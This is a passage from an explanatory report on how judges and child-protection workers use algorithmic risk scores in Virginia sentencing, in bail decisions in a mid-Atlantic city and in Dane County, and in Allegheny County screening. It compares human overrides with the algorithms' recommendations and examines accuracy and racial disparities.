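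Virginia also introduced a separate score for sex offenders in 2001, which could only raise the top of the guideline range, by 50%, 100% or 300%. The working paper found that sentences for rape nevertheless became about 24% shorter on average. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they could point to a low score as a second opinion if someone they released committed another crime. This supports the idea that a score can shield judges from blame, although the sample was small.

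### Who received longer or shorter sentences at the same score

The published appendix compares defendants who had the same risk score, the same guideline sentence and the same judge. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants. Sentences were about 12% shorter for women, 8% shorter for married people and 7% shorter for unemployed people, and about 13% longer for Black defendants.

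Judges may have departed from the recommendation because they knew something about risk that the score left out. The working paper tested this with an alternative risk score and found no link between that score and judges' decisions to depart. But the alternative score used much the same court records as the official one, so the test could not detect anything a judge had learned in the courtroom.

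Stevenson and Doleac think judges had other aims. A judge might sympathise with someone who sold drugs because they had no job, or hesitate to separate a mother from her children. In the 2024 abstract, they write more cautiously that the departures are "suggestive of alternative objectives". Mercy does not easily explain the longer sentences for Black defendants.

### Why youth counted both ways

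Young people reoffend more often, so a sentence meant only to prevent crime would be harsher for a 20-year-old than for a 40-year-old with the same record. But courts have long treated the young as less to blame, because they are more impulsive and many will grow out of crime. *Young and Dangerous*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that punishing young offenders more severely for the same conduct contradicts centuries of legal doctrine.

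A judge who doesn't know what goes into a score can act against this principle by accident. *Breaking open the "black box"* (Prison Policy Initiative, 2018) summarises an argument by Stevenson and the law professor Christopher Slobogin that judges may end up treating youth as a reason for more blame. They may read a high score as a sign of bad character when much of it comes from the defendant's age. In a survey of Virginia judges, only 29% said they were "very familiar" with the tool they used.

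Something like this may have happened in Virginia, because the tool made sentencing harsher for the young. After its adoption, defendants under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12%. But judges softened this effect. In the working paper, they were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and guideline sentence, whether the score was below or above the cutoff.

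These comparisons probably overstate how much active leniency judges showed young defendants. If a 21-year-old and a 45-year-old have the same score, the older one must have more points from other factors, such as recent arrests. A judge who ignored age and considered only those other factors would still tend to give the younger defendant a shorter sentence.

Leniency towards the young is not always a considered choice. In Pennsylvania, Campbell (2023) found that offenders sentenced just after their 20th birthday were 3.5 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those sentenced just before it, although nobody becomes much more culpable or dangerous in a few days. Campbell found no evidence of a conscious reason and concluded that unconscious bias was the best available explanation. Virginia's judges may respond to age in a similar way, but that would explain only a sudden change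 at a particular birthday, not the broader preference for leniency.

If the preference is deliberate, researchers who simulate replacing judges with algorithms may overestimate the benefits. They count the release of a high-risk 19-year-old as a mistake, but the judge may have known the risk and accepted it, in which case a more accurate score would not change the decision.

### What strict adherence would have done

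Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. The results depend on how "following" is defined, because diversion from prison could mean either probation or a shorter jail term, and the tool recommended nothing for people above the cutoff. The published appendix gives four versions of the simulation. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the chance of incarceration.

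| Sentencing rule | All eligible defendants | Under-23s relative to older defendants | Black relative to white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody below the cutoff goes to jail or prison | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| Below the cutoff, people facing jail go free and people facing prison get 12 months in jail | −7 | +8 | 0 |
| As in the second row, and people above the cutoff get the average sentence for their score and guideline | +5 | +11 | −2 |
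| As in the first row, and people above the cutoff get the average sentence for their score and guideline | −7 | +16 | +1 |

All of the four rules except the third reduce incarceration. The third increases it because it gives an average sentence to everyone above the cutoff, including the roughly 16% whom judges actually diverted. Young defendants fare worse relative to older ones under every rule, and the decline is two to four times as large as the one that actually occurred.

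None of the changes in the table is statistically significant for Black defendants. However, the first rule would have made their sentences about 18% longer relative to white defendants' sentences. That rule has the largest gap between sentences for low and high scores, so it magnifies the effect of any racial difference in who gets a low score. In the working paper's main simulation, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants', but this increase also shrank under milder rules.

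The simulations change only the sentence each defendant receives. Stevenson and Doleac assume that prosecutors would have filed the same charges and offered the same plea deals even if a low score guaranteed release. They chose not to simulate recidivism because nobody can observe what crimes an imprisoned person would have committed outside.

In the working paper, defendants just above the cutoff were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, partly because more of them were locked up for some of that time. Diverting everyone below the cutoff would therefore probably have led to some additional crime.

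A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, led by Yi-Jen Ho and described in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Recidivism was about 14% when judges followed a recommendation to divert someone and about 26% when they incarcerated the person anyway. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces recidivism. But judges chose whom to incarcerate, and if they picked people who were riskier, the same gap would appear even if incarceration had no effect on reoffending. The gap would then be evidence that judges chose well when to override the recommendations.

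### The racial gap, statewide and among the most responsive judges

The recommendations themselves favoured white defendants. Among people facing prison, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to fall below the cutoff than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. The inputs that contributed most to the gap in scores were earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status.

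Even so, the published paper's estimates show no detectable effect of the tool on racial disparities statewide, compared with judges sentencing without it. The estimates do not rule out an increase of up to about 14% in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Stevenson, announcing the paper in January 2024, suggested that the tool made little difference because judges already sentenced in a racially disparate way.

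The working paper reported, however, that racial disparities grew among the judges who responded most to the recommendation, meaning those whose sentences changed most at the cutoff. In their courts, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants' (significant only at the 10% level), and their sentences grew by about 17%. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black ones.

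This finding is fragile. A single judge handles few cases near the cutoff, so the ranking of judges is noisy, and Stevenson and Doleac called the analysis exploratory. Neither the published abstract nor the appendix repeats the finding. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2021) announced a lecture by Stevenson with a revised abstract, which instead reported that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants than for Black ones. The working paper had found no significant racial difference below the cutoff.

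Ho's results agree with the revised abstract. When the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, Black defendants were 6% less likely to get one than similar white defendants, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. This looks like selective adherence. Geography explained much of the gap in Kentucky, but it cannot explain the longer sentences in Virginia's published figures, which compare defendants before the same judge. Differences in plea bargains or legal representation could still explain them.

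### Why the tool's influence faded

In the working paper, the jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, had shrunk a year later, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. Judges diverted 45 to 50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35 to 40% by 2017. The effects of Kentucky's reform faded in a similar way.

Virginia's judges relied on the recommendation less as they gained experience, and even at the start they overrode it in more than half of cases. This is evidence against the kind of automation bias in which people stop checking a system as they get used to it. However, the judges may have relied on the score too much when they became harsher with people above the cutoff. A high score carried some information about risk, but the commission had designed the tool to find people to release.

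Judges' weak commitment to the risk score is a good explanation for how seldom they followed it. Only half of the judges in a statewide survey said they always or almost always considered the score, and one remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." Brandon Garrett and John Monahan likewise found in *Judging Risk* that judges varied greatly in how they used the score and were divided about it. The strictest judges diverted about 20% of low-risk offenders, and the most lenient diverted almost 70%. Some judges said their area had too few alternatives to jail, but diversion was also low in many of the most populous counties.

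The state gave reluctant judges little reason to change. In 2009 compliance with the guidelines became a formal part of judges' reappointment reviews, but judges already complied if they jailed a low-risk defendant for the usual term.

A lack of commitment from the start cannot by itself explain why the score's effect later shrank. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the influence of the early training and the novelty wore off, or that judges tried the score and did not find it useful. The second explanation is plausible because the score ranked people only slightly better than chance. The commission also raised the cutoff by three points in July 2004, about when the effect began to shrink, but the change affected too few defendants for Stevenson and Doleac to measure its impact.

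Virginia revised the score in 2013, removing the socioeconomic factors, such as employment. The working paper found no resulting change in incarceration, racial disparities or recidivism. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission still uses a nonviolent risk assessment for drug and property offenders.

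## Bail judges in one US city and in Dane County: whether overrides improve decisions

Virginia's judges had aims besides preventing crime, but bail judges often have a narrower job. Many American courts expect them to release people before trial unless the risk of a missed court date or a new crime is too high, which makes it easier to tell whether an override was correct. Researchers have tried to do this in two places, and their results seem to conflict. In a large mid-Atlantic city, most judges made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode its advice. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone.

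### The outcomes nobody can observe

When a judge releases someone against an algorithm's advice, court records later show whether that person returned to court and avoided a new arrest. The records show almost nothing about how someone detained against the algorithm's advice would have behaved if released, because a person in jail has little chance to skip court or commit a burglary. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem because the outcomes, or "labels", exist only for people whom a judge selected for release.

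Detained people may differ from released people with the same score, because judges can consider information that the score leaves out. Suppose 100 defendants share a score and a judge releases 80 of them, of whom 12 (15%) commit a new crime. The judge detains the other 20 because they threatened a witness, which the score leaves out, and 8 of them (40%) would have committed a crime if released. An analyst who applied the 15% rate to everyone would expect only 3 crimes from the detained group, and would wrongly conclude that the judge had no insight beyond the score.

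Courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random offer a way around this. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who gets the same mix of defendants as any colleague but releases nearly everybody. The misconduct rate among those released is therefore close to the rate for all defendants, including those whom stricter judges would have jailed.

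Few real judges release every defendant, so researchers extrapolate. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 14% among the people they release, extending the straight line gives 15% for a judge who releases everyone. The estimate depends on the trend continuing in a straight line, and it is more reliable where some judges already release almost everyone.

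### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this method to 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had been giving its judges risk scores since the mid-2000s and had built and tested the tool on its own defendants. Judges worked rotating shifts, so the assignment of judges was close to random among people arrested at the same time.

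Judges received a report on each defendant with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. About 16% of defendants scored 6 for new arrest, which led to a recommendation to detain. The rest were recommended for release, sometimes with regular check-ins. Judges generally decided from the report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

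The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12% of those for release and 54% of those for detention, so most people with the highest score were released anyway. The recommendations still had some influence, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

A judge can override an algorithm just because the judge is stricter or more lenient than the city's policy, which is not an error of prediction. To remove this difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The measure for each judge is

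ΔM = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate among people the algorithm would have released

where misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. A positive ΔM means that the judge picked worse than the algorithm.

The average was 2.4 percentage points, which is about 15% of the judges' average misconduct rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Sixty-nine percent of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. Angelova and colleagues repeat these conclusions in the abstract of the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

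The comparison with a lottery is the most surprising result and one of the least certain. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released. If both figures are right, the detained defendants would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%, lower than the released group's. But the 14.7% is an extrapolation with a margin of error of about 2 points, so the detained group could also have been somewhat riskier than the released group. Even at the 14.7% rate, releasing everyone would have raised total misconduct from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to miss court.

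The finding that the average judge did worse than the algorithm is much firmer than the estimate that 90% of judges did, which has a margin of error from about 78% to 100%. The finding about the average judge held when Angelova and colleagues changed the method of extrapolation, and when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. There is also good evidence that the differences between judges were real, because a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

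### What the better judges relied on

Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group to find out what set the successful ones apart. The label "high-skill" is generous, because individual results were noisy and the group includes every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm. On average, the high-skill group had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm, and the low-skill group had 3.5 points more.

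The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in the score in much the same way. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than another defendant with the same score. They differed in how they used facts that the score didn't include.

Low-skill judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were more willing than their colleagues to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people whom court staff had flagged for an aggravating factor such as a threat to a witness, although both the charge and the flag predicted misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, low-skill judges said they gave more weight to demographics, especially race, while high-skill judges said they gave more weight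 to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

Low-skill judges also reacted more to shocking cases. Occasionally a judge saw a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case is almost no help in judging the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rates hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Most of the people affected were low-risk defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. These overrides clearly widened a racial gap in release rates, at least for a few days.

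Better prediction may explain only part of the high-skill judges' success. They set money bail about 10 percentage points less often and were more likely to order supervision (by 13 points) or drug and alcohol conditions (by 9 points). If supervision or treatment prevents some misconduct, these judges would have had better results even with the same defendants.

The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. Angelova and colleagues measured how much more often each judge released white defendants than non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were more likely to be among them, though they did not eliminate the gap.

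A court would struggle to identify its best judges in advance, because experience, gender, race, political party and the rate of overrides did not predict skill. The only predictor was a background in law enforcement. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Removing every judge's discretion would improve the average decision but also prevent the overrides that improve decisions.

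### A randomised trial in Dane County

All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score, so researchers could not compare their decisions with and without it. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in Dane County. They believe their study, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, was the first real-world randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges.

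The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, the same tool that Kentucky used for automatic release. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime on six levels each, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. It uses criminal history and age, but not race or gender. A local formula turns the results into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, a written promise to return that requires no payment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court employees calculated the scores for every case, but they gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not steer cases into one group, because only one clerk knew which numbers were coming up.

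The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest with or without the printout, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job or family. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, the officials who ran these hearings were court commissioners, who did not have to follow the recommendation. Imai and colleagues refer only to "the judge" and report averages over all decisions, so their results do not show whether some commissioners used the score better than others.

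The detailed results cover 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions with the algorithm's recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

| Decision and recommendation | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as recommended | 54.1% | 57.3% |
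| Cash bail, as recommended | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature bond, against a recommendation for cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, against a recommendation for a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing it added less than 6 percentage points, so the second figure alone could make the judge seem more reliant on the tool than they were. Among people recommended for cash bail, the share who got it rose from 43% to 52% when the judge saw the recommendation, and among everyone else it fell from 15% to 11%. These changes cancelled out, so the judge set cash bail in about 25% of cases either way.

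### Measuring accuracy without seeing every outcome

Random assignment also avoids part of the selective labels problem without extrapolation. Nobody knows how many people who had to post cash bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. But the share of all defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both halves of the trial. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these defendants in one half, they must be setting unnecessary cash bail for fewer of them in that half.

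Imai and colleagues' counts show how this works for new crime. Without the score, 494 of the 943 arrested people (52.4%) got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) with the score. Unnecessary cash bail must therefore have fallen by the same 0.7 points, although nobody can say from what level. The share who got a signature bond and did commit a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, these changes reduced errors by 1.7 points (adding the changes before rounding).

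A difference that small could easily be chance. After adjusting for the characteristics of each case, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in accuracy for missed court dates, new crime or violent crime. They consider their estimates fairly precise. However, the margin of error on the raw counts for new crime is about 7 points either way, so the first year's data can't rule out that the score helped or harmed moderately.

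Accuracy did not change significantly for white or non-white people, or for women or men. The decisions themselves moved slightly differently for each group. These are the shares who got a signature bond, calculated from Imai and colleagues' counts:

| Group | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| White | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-white | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
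| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |

The racial gap was 3.9 points without the score and 1.3 points with it, a change that could easily be due to chance. The gap between women and men grew from 5.5 to 12 points. Imai and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter with high-risk men. But only 400 of the arrested people were women, so this result could also be due to chance.

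In the trial's final report, released in January 2024, Danser, Greiner and colleagues found that the score moved commissioners' decisions modestly towards the recommendations but did not change new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. By then the county had been giving officials the score in every assessed case for four years, according to MDRC (2023), a research organisation that works with the county.

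### What the tool would have done alone

The tool recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge set it for about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the county had followed every recommendation. In most disagreements, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so what the person did without cash bail is on record. In the rest, the judge set cash bail, and nobody knows what the person would have done without it. For those cases, they calculated the tool's best and worst possible results.

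Even with this uncertainty, the tool alone would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, especially for non-white people, without clearly catching more of the people who went on to commit misconduct. The judge's overrides, which were mostly lenient, therefore spared people unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and it too was harsher than the judge.

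Whether the judge did better than the tool overall depends on how bad one considers each error. For violent crime, the judge clearly did better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one new violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. Below these values the results are inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any value that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested.

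### Why the two studies rank judge and algorithm differently

The most important difference between the two studies is how they treat the algorithm's strictness. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked people. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the Dane County recommendations unchanged, so an overly strict cutoff counted against the tool.

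The same judge and algorithm can swap places under these two methods. Take an invented group of 100 people, of whom 20 would commit a crime if released:

| Who decides | People on cash bail | Unnecessary bail | Crimes by released people | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Algorithm with its own cutoff | 36 | 26 | 10 | 36 |
| Algorithm with the judge's bail rate | 25 | 17 | 12 | 29 |

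The algorithm ranks people slightly better than the judge does, but its strict cutoff makes its decisions worse in practice. A county in this position should relax the cutoff before it considers restricting overrides. The Dane County results do not show whether this happened there, because the published comparison does not hold the bail rate fixed.

The studies also differed in their tools, decisions and outcomes. The mid-Atlantic city had built its algorithm from local data, while Dane County used a tool also used in many other places. In the city, Angelova and colleagues compared people released from jail with people kept there. In Dane County, the harsher decision was to require cash bail, which did not always mean detention because someone might pay it and leave the same day. Angelova and colleagues combined missed court dates and new arrests into one outcome, while the Dane County researchers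 analysed them separately.

Judges may also be more likely to improve on an algorithm when they have useful information it lacks, though neither study tested this directly. Dane County's commissioners had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers, while the city's judges usually decided from the report before anyone spoke.

### Racial gaps when judges follow the advice

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, compared judges who often followed a pretrial tool's recommendations with judges who seldom did. They report that the first group released more than three times as many defendants, with no difference in recidivism. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the advice more. Leniency could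 explain part of this. If a tool mostly recommends release, a judge who releases nearly everyone will usually agree with it and have a small racial gap in detention, even without paying any attention to the tool.

Even if judges followed every recommendation, a racial gap would remain if the recommendations were unequal. Arnold and colleagues estimated how large this gap could be in New York City. They built a machine-learning algorithm that did not use race or ethnicity and set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the city's actual release rate. They then compared white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct by extrapolating across judges.

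Their measure is the average of two racial gaps in release recommendations, one among defendants who would commit misconduct if released and one among those who would not, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose 30% of defendants would commit misconduct. If the algorithm recommends release for white defendants 15 percentage points more often in that group and 5 points more often in the other, the overall gap is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 8 points.

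The actual estimate was also 8 points, mostly because the algorithm recommended release more often for white defendants who would go on to miss court or get arrested than for Black defendants who would do the same. The 8-point gap accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in the algorithm's recommendations, and the rest reflected differences in misconduct rates. A simpler model based on a widely used pretrial tool produced a similar gap. Leaving out race does not prevent this, because facts such as past arrests are correlated with race.

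Arnold and colleagues had to rely on recorded misconduct, which includes new arrests. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, Black defendants who appear to have the same potential for misconduct as white defendants have behaved better than them, and the true gap is larger than 8 points.

### Judges who cite the score when it suits them

Adherence rates also don't measure how judges use a score in the courtroom. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in different parts of the United States, along with prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers. The judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, such as detention or restrictive release conditions, rather than using them as a consistent guide.

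Esthappan traces this to three pressures. Judges had to get through large caseloads, typically in hearings of about five minutes. They had to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, two legal duties that often conflict. They also had to follow the law under public scrutiny. Citing a high score made a harsh decision look objective and helped with all three.

This fits Albright's suggestion that recommendations can change how risky a decision is for the judge, although here a high score made harsh decisions easier to defend, while Kentucky's recommendations made lenient ones easier to defend. If the judge had decided before looking at the score, the case still counts towards adherence but involves no deference.

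The interviews cannot show how common selective citation is, because they covered 27 judges, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings in the four courts, and Esthappan chose the courts partly for convenience. But selective citation would help explain why judges can speak well of a tool that rarely changes their decisions. In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations.

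### The wider evidence is thin

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole, and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They found no sign that judges rely too much on the scores. As evidence, they cite the high override rates in Virginia, Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city, and the decline in the score's influence over time in Virginia. They report 70% adherence to the recommendations among Dane County judges who saw the score, but that figure is for judges who did not see it.

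Frequent overrides are weaker evidence against automation bias than the review implies, because a judge can reject good advice in many cases and still accept bad advice in others. In Dane County, the score made the judge more likely to set cash bail for people the tool rated as risky, although the tool recommended cash bail too often. In the mid-Atlantic city, the evidence points more towards algorithm aversion, since most judges would have done better by following the algorithm's ranking.

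Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report two systematic reviews. In 2019, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found that places using risk tools had lower incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and slightly lower recidivism (0.85). If half of all defendants would otherwise be locked up, an odds ratio of 0.63 implies a fall to about 39%. But Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias and considered the evidence weak.

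The evidence on race has the same weakness. In 2024, Spencer Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles and found little sign that risk tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but they also found few high-quality studies.

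## Allegheny County child protection: faulty scores, overrides and racial gaps

Researchers can rarely tell whether court staff accept wrong advice, because nobody knows which risk scores are wrong. A software fault made it possible to test this among child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county's child-protection agency introduced a risk score in August 2016, and for more than a year the fault gave staff wrong scores for many families, which researchers could later compare with corrected ones. Researchers also used the county's records to study the gap between Black and white families, but their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

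### From a phone call to an investigation

When a teacher, doctor or neighbour reports a family (a "referral"), state staff first classify the allegation. The county must investigate alleged abuse, but its staff decide whether to investigate allegations that are mainly of neglect. These discretionary cases made up 85% of the referrals that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. About half involved a Black child, in a county where 13.5% of people are Black.

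A hotline worker takes down the allegation, looks up the family in county records and recommends investigating or closing the referral. A supervisor makes the final decision. If the supervisor opens an investigation, a different employee visits the home and has 60 days to reach a conclusion. In severe cases a court may order the child's removal to foster care. Investigators never see the risk score, so it can affect removals only by changing which families they visit.

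The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Rhema Vaithianathan, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues built for the county from nearly 77,000 past referrals. It uses records of earlier referrals, court cases, jail stays and behavioural health treatment, but not race. The first version, in use until November 2018, made two predictions for each child:

- the chance of another referral within two years if the county did not investigate
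- the chance of removal from home within two years if it did

The software converted each prediction to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the referral. If the removal score was 18 or more, staff saw a "mandatory" flag to investigate, which a supervisor could override by documenting a reason. The county later dropped the prediction of a second call, because such calls often have nothing to do with serious abuse, and began closing some low-scoring referrals by default.

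### How the fault tested for automation bias

The fault arose because the tool's database queries about a family's history sometimes returned zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) first studied its effects in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. A follow-up with nearly the same title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, used regressions to compare 12,680 referrals from the 19 months before the tool with 10,946 from its first 17 months.

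By the follow-up's count, the displayed score matched the corrected one in only 22% of referrals, was too low in 53% and was too high in 24%. Most errors were small, and some arose only because information about the family changed after the call. But of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a flag, 1,958 (69%) did not, while 41 had a flag by mistake. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the fault affected a small fraction of referrals, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

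Suppose two families both have a correct score of 18, but the screen shows 18 for one and 12 for the other. Workers who rely only on the screen will investigate the second family less often, which is an error of omission. If the screen instead shows 18 for a family whose correct score is 12, these workers may investigate needlessly, which is an error of commission. Workers who also use other information will make fewer errors of both kinds.

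Workers did not make the expected errors of omission. Among families with the same correct score, the odds that workers would investigate were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. Workers also investigated high-risk families at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared.

This rules out the possibility that workers blindly followed the displayed scores, but the scores may still have had a weaker influence. The errors were not random. Families whose scores were too low turned out to need more help, and once investigated, they had nearly three times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. Workers might have investigated even more of these families if they had seen the correct scores.

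Cases where the flag appeared by mistake offer weak evidence of automation bias. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high in those cases, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. But with only 41 such referrals, neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

Workers did take the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 77% of referrals that qualified for the flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. They therefore closed the other 23% of referrals that qualified. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors overrode the flag for 21% of children. But the paper used corrected scores, so in many of these cases the supervisor had probably never seen a flag. The 23% and 21% figures are therefore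 better measures of how often workers disagreed with the tool than of how willing they were to override it.

### What workers could see

When the software read a family's history as zero, a worker could still find the real history in the county's records. The worker also knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not include. Many staff had learned to make these decisions before 2016, without a score. Fogliato and colleagues think these conditions helped workers avoid errors but could not test them separately. They leave open whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

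The tool did not show which factors produced its scores. A list of the main factors could have exposed the fault, for example by showing no earlier referrals for a family that had several. But the list could also have made workers less likely to check the records themselves.

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021. One caseworker wanted to close a referral with a score of 20, reasoning that a home investigation would achieve nothing because the child was already in juvenile custody. Another wanted to override a low-risk default because a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. Staff mostly looked for immediate danger, while the tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. So some overrides, as in Virginia, were disagreements about the aim of the decision rather than corrections of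 a bad prediction.

In a 2024 review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that some workers felt pressure to follow it or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it. One caseworker mistakenly told Cheng and colleagues that staff had to investigate every referral labelled "high risk", which meant a score of 15 or higher.

### Workers compared with the tool alone

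Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. They chose 15 because the "high risk" label started there and it gave about as many investigations as there actually were. Between August 2016 and May 2018, this rule would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates of Black and white children, compared with 9 points under workers' actual decisions.

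Workers did not narrow the gap by treating Black families more leniently than white families with the same recommendation. This is clear from the override rates, calculated here from the paper's figures:

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone would investigate | 71% | 51% |
| Workers closed the referral although the tool would investigate | 31% of these | 35% of these |
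| Workers investigated although the tool would not | 45% of the rest | 40% of the rest |
| Workers actually investigated | 62% | 53% |

Both kinds of override slightly favoured white children. The gap still shrank because workers overrode the tool so often, in both directions and for both groups, that the scores had less influence on decisions. Deciding by coin flip would remove the gap completely, but it would not be fair. If workers had overridden the tool at the same rates for Black children as for white children, the gap would have been about 5 points instead of 9.

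Differences in risk scores may explain some of the other 4 points. Among children who would have been investigated based on the tool's score alone, 52% of Black children and 44% of white children qualified for the mandatory flag, so the Black children in this group had higher scores on average.

Five caseworkers said they tried to account for racial bias in who gets reported, while others said they paid no attention to race. One supervisor said the smaller racial gap was not intended.

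The workers' decisions matched later outcomes 46.5% of the time, while the tool's would have matched 51%. But Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if a new referral or a removal followed, which are the events the tool was built to predict. An investigation that found a hungry child and got the family help could count as a mistake.

The county objected that the data were out of date and supplied new data, so Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. They again found that the tool alone would have produced a larger racial gap than the workers did. Some smaller results changed, including the before-and-after difference in how often the county investigated.

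### The gap before and after the tool

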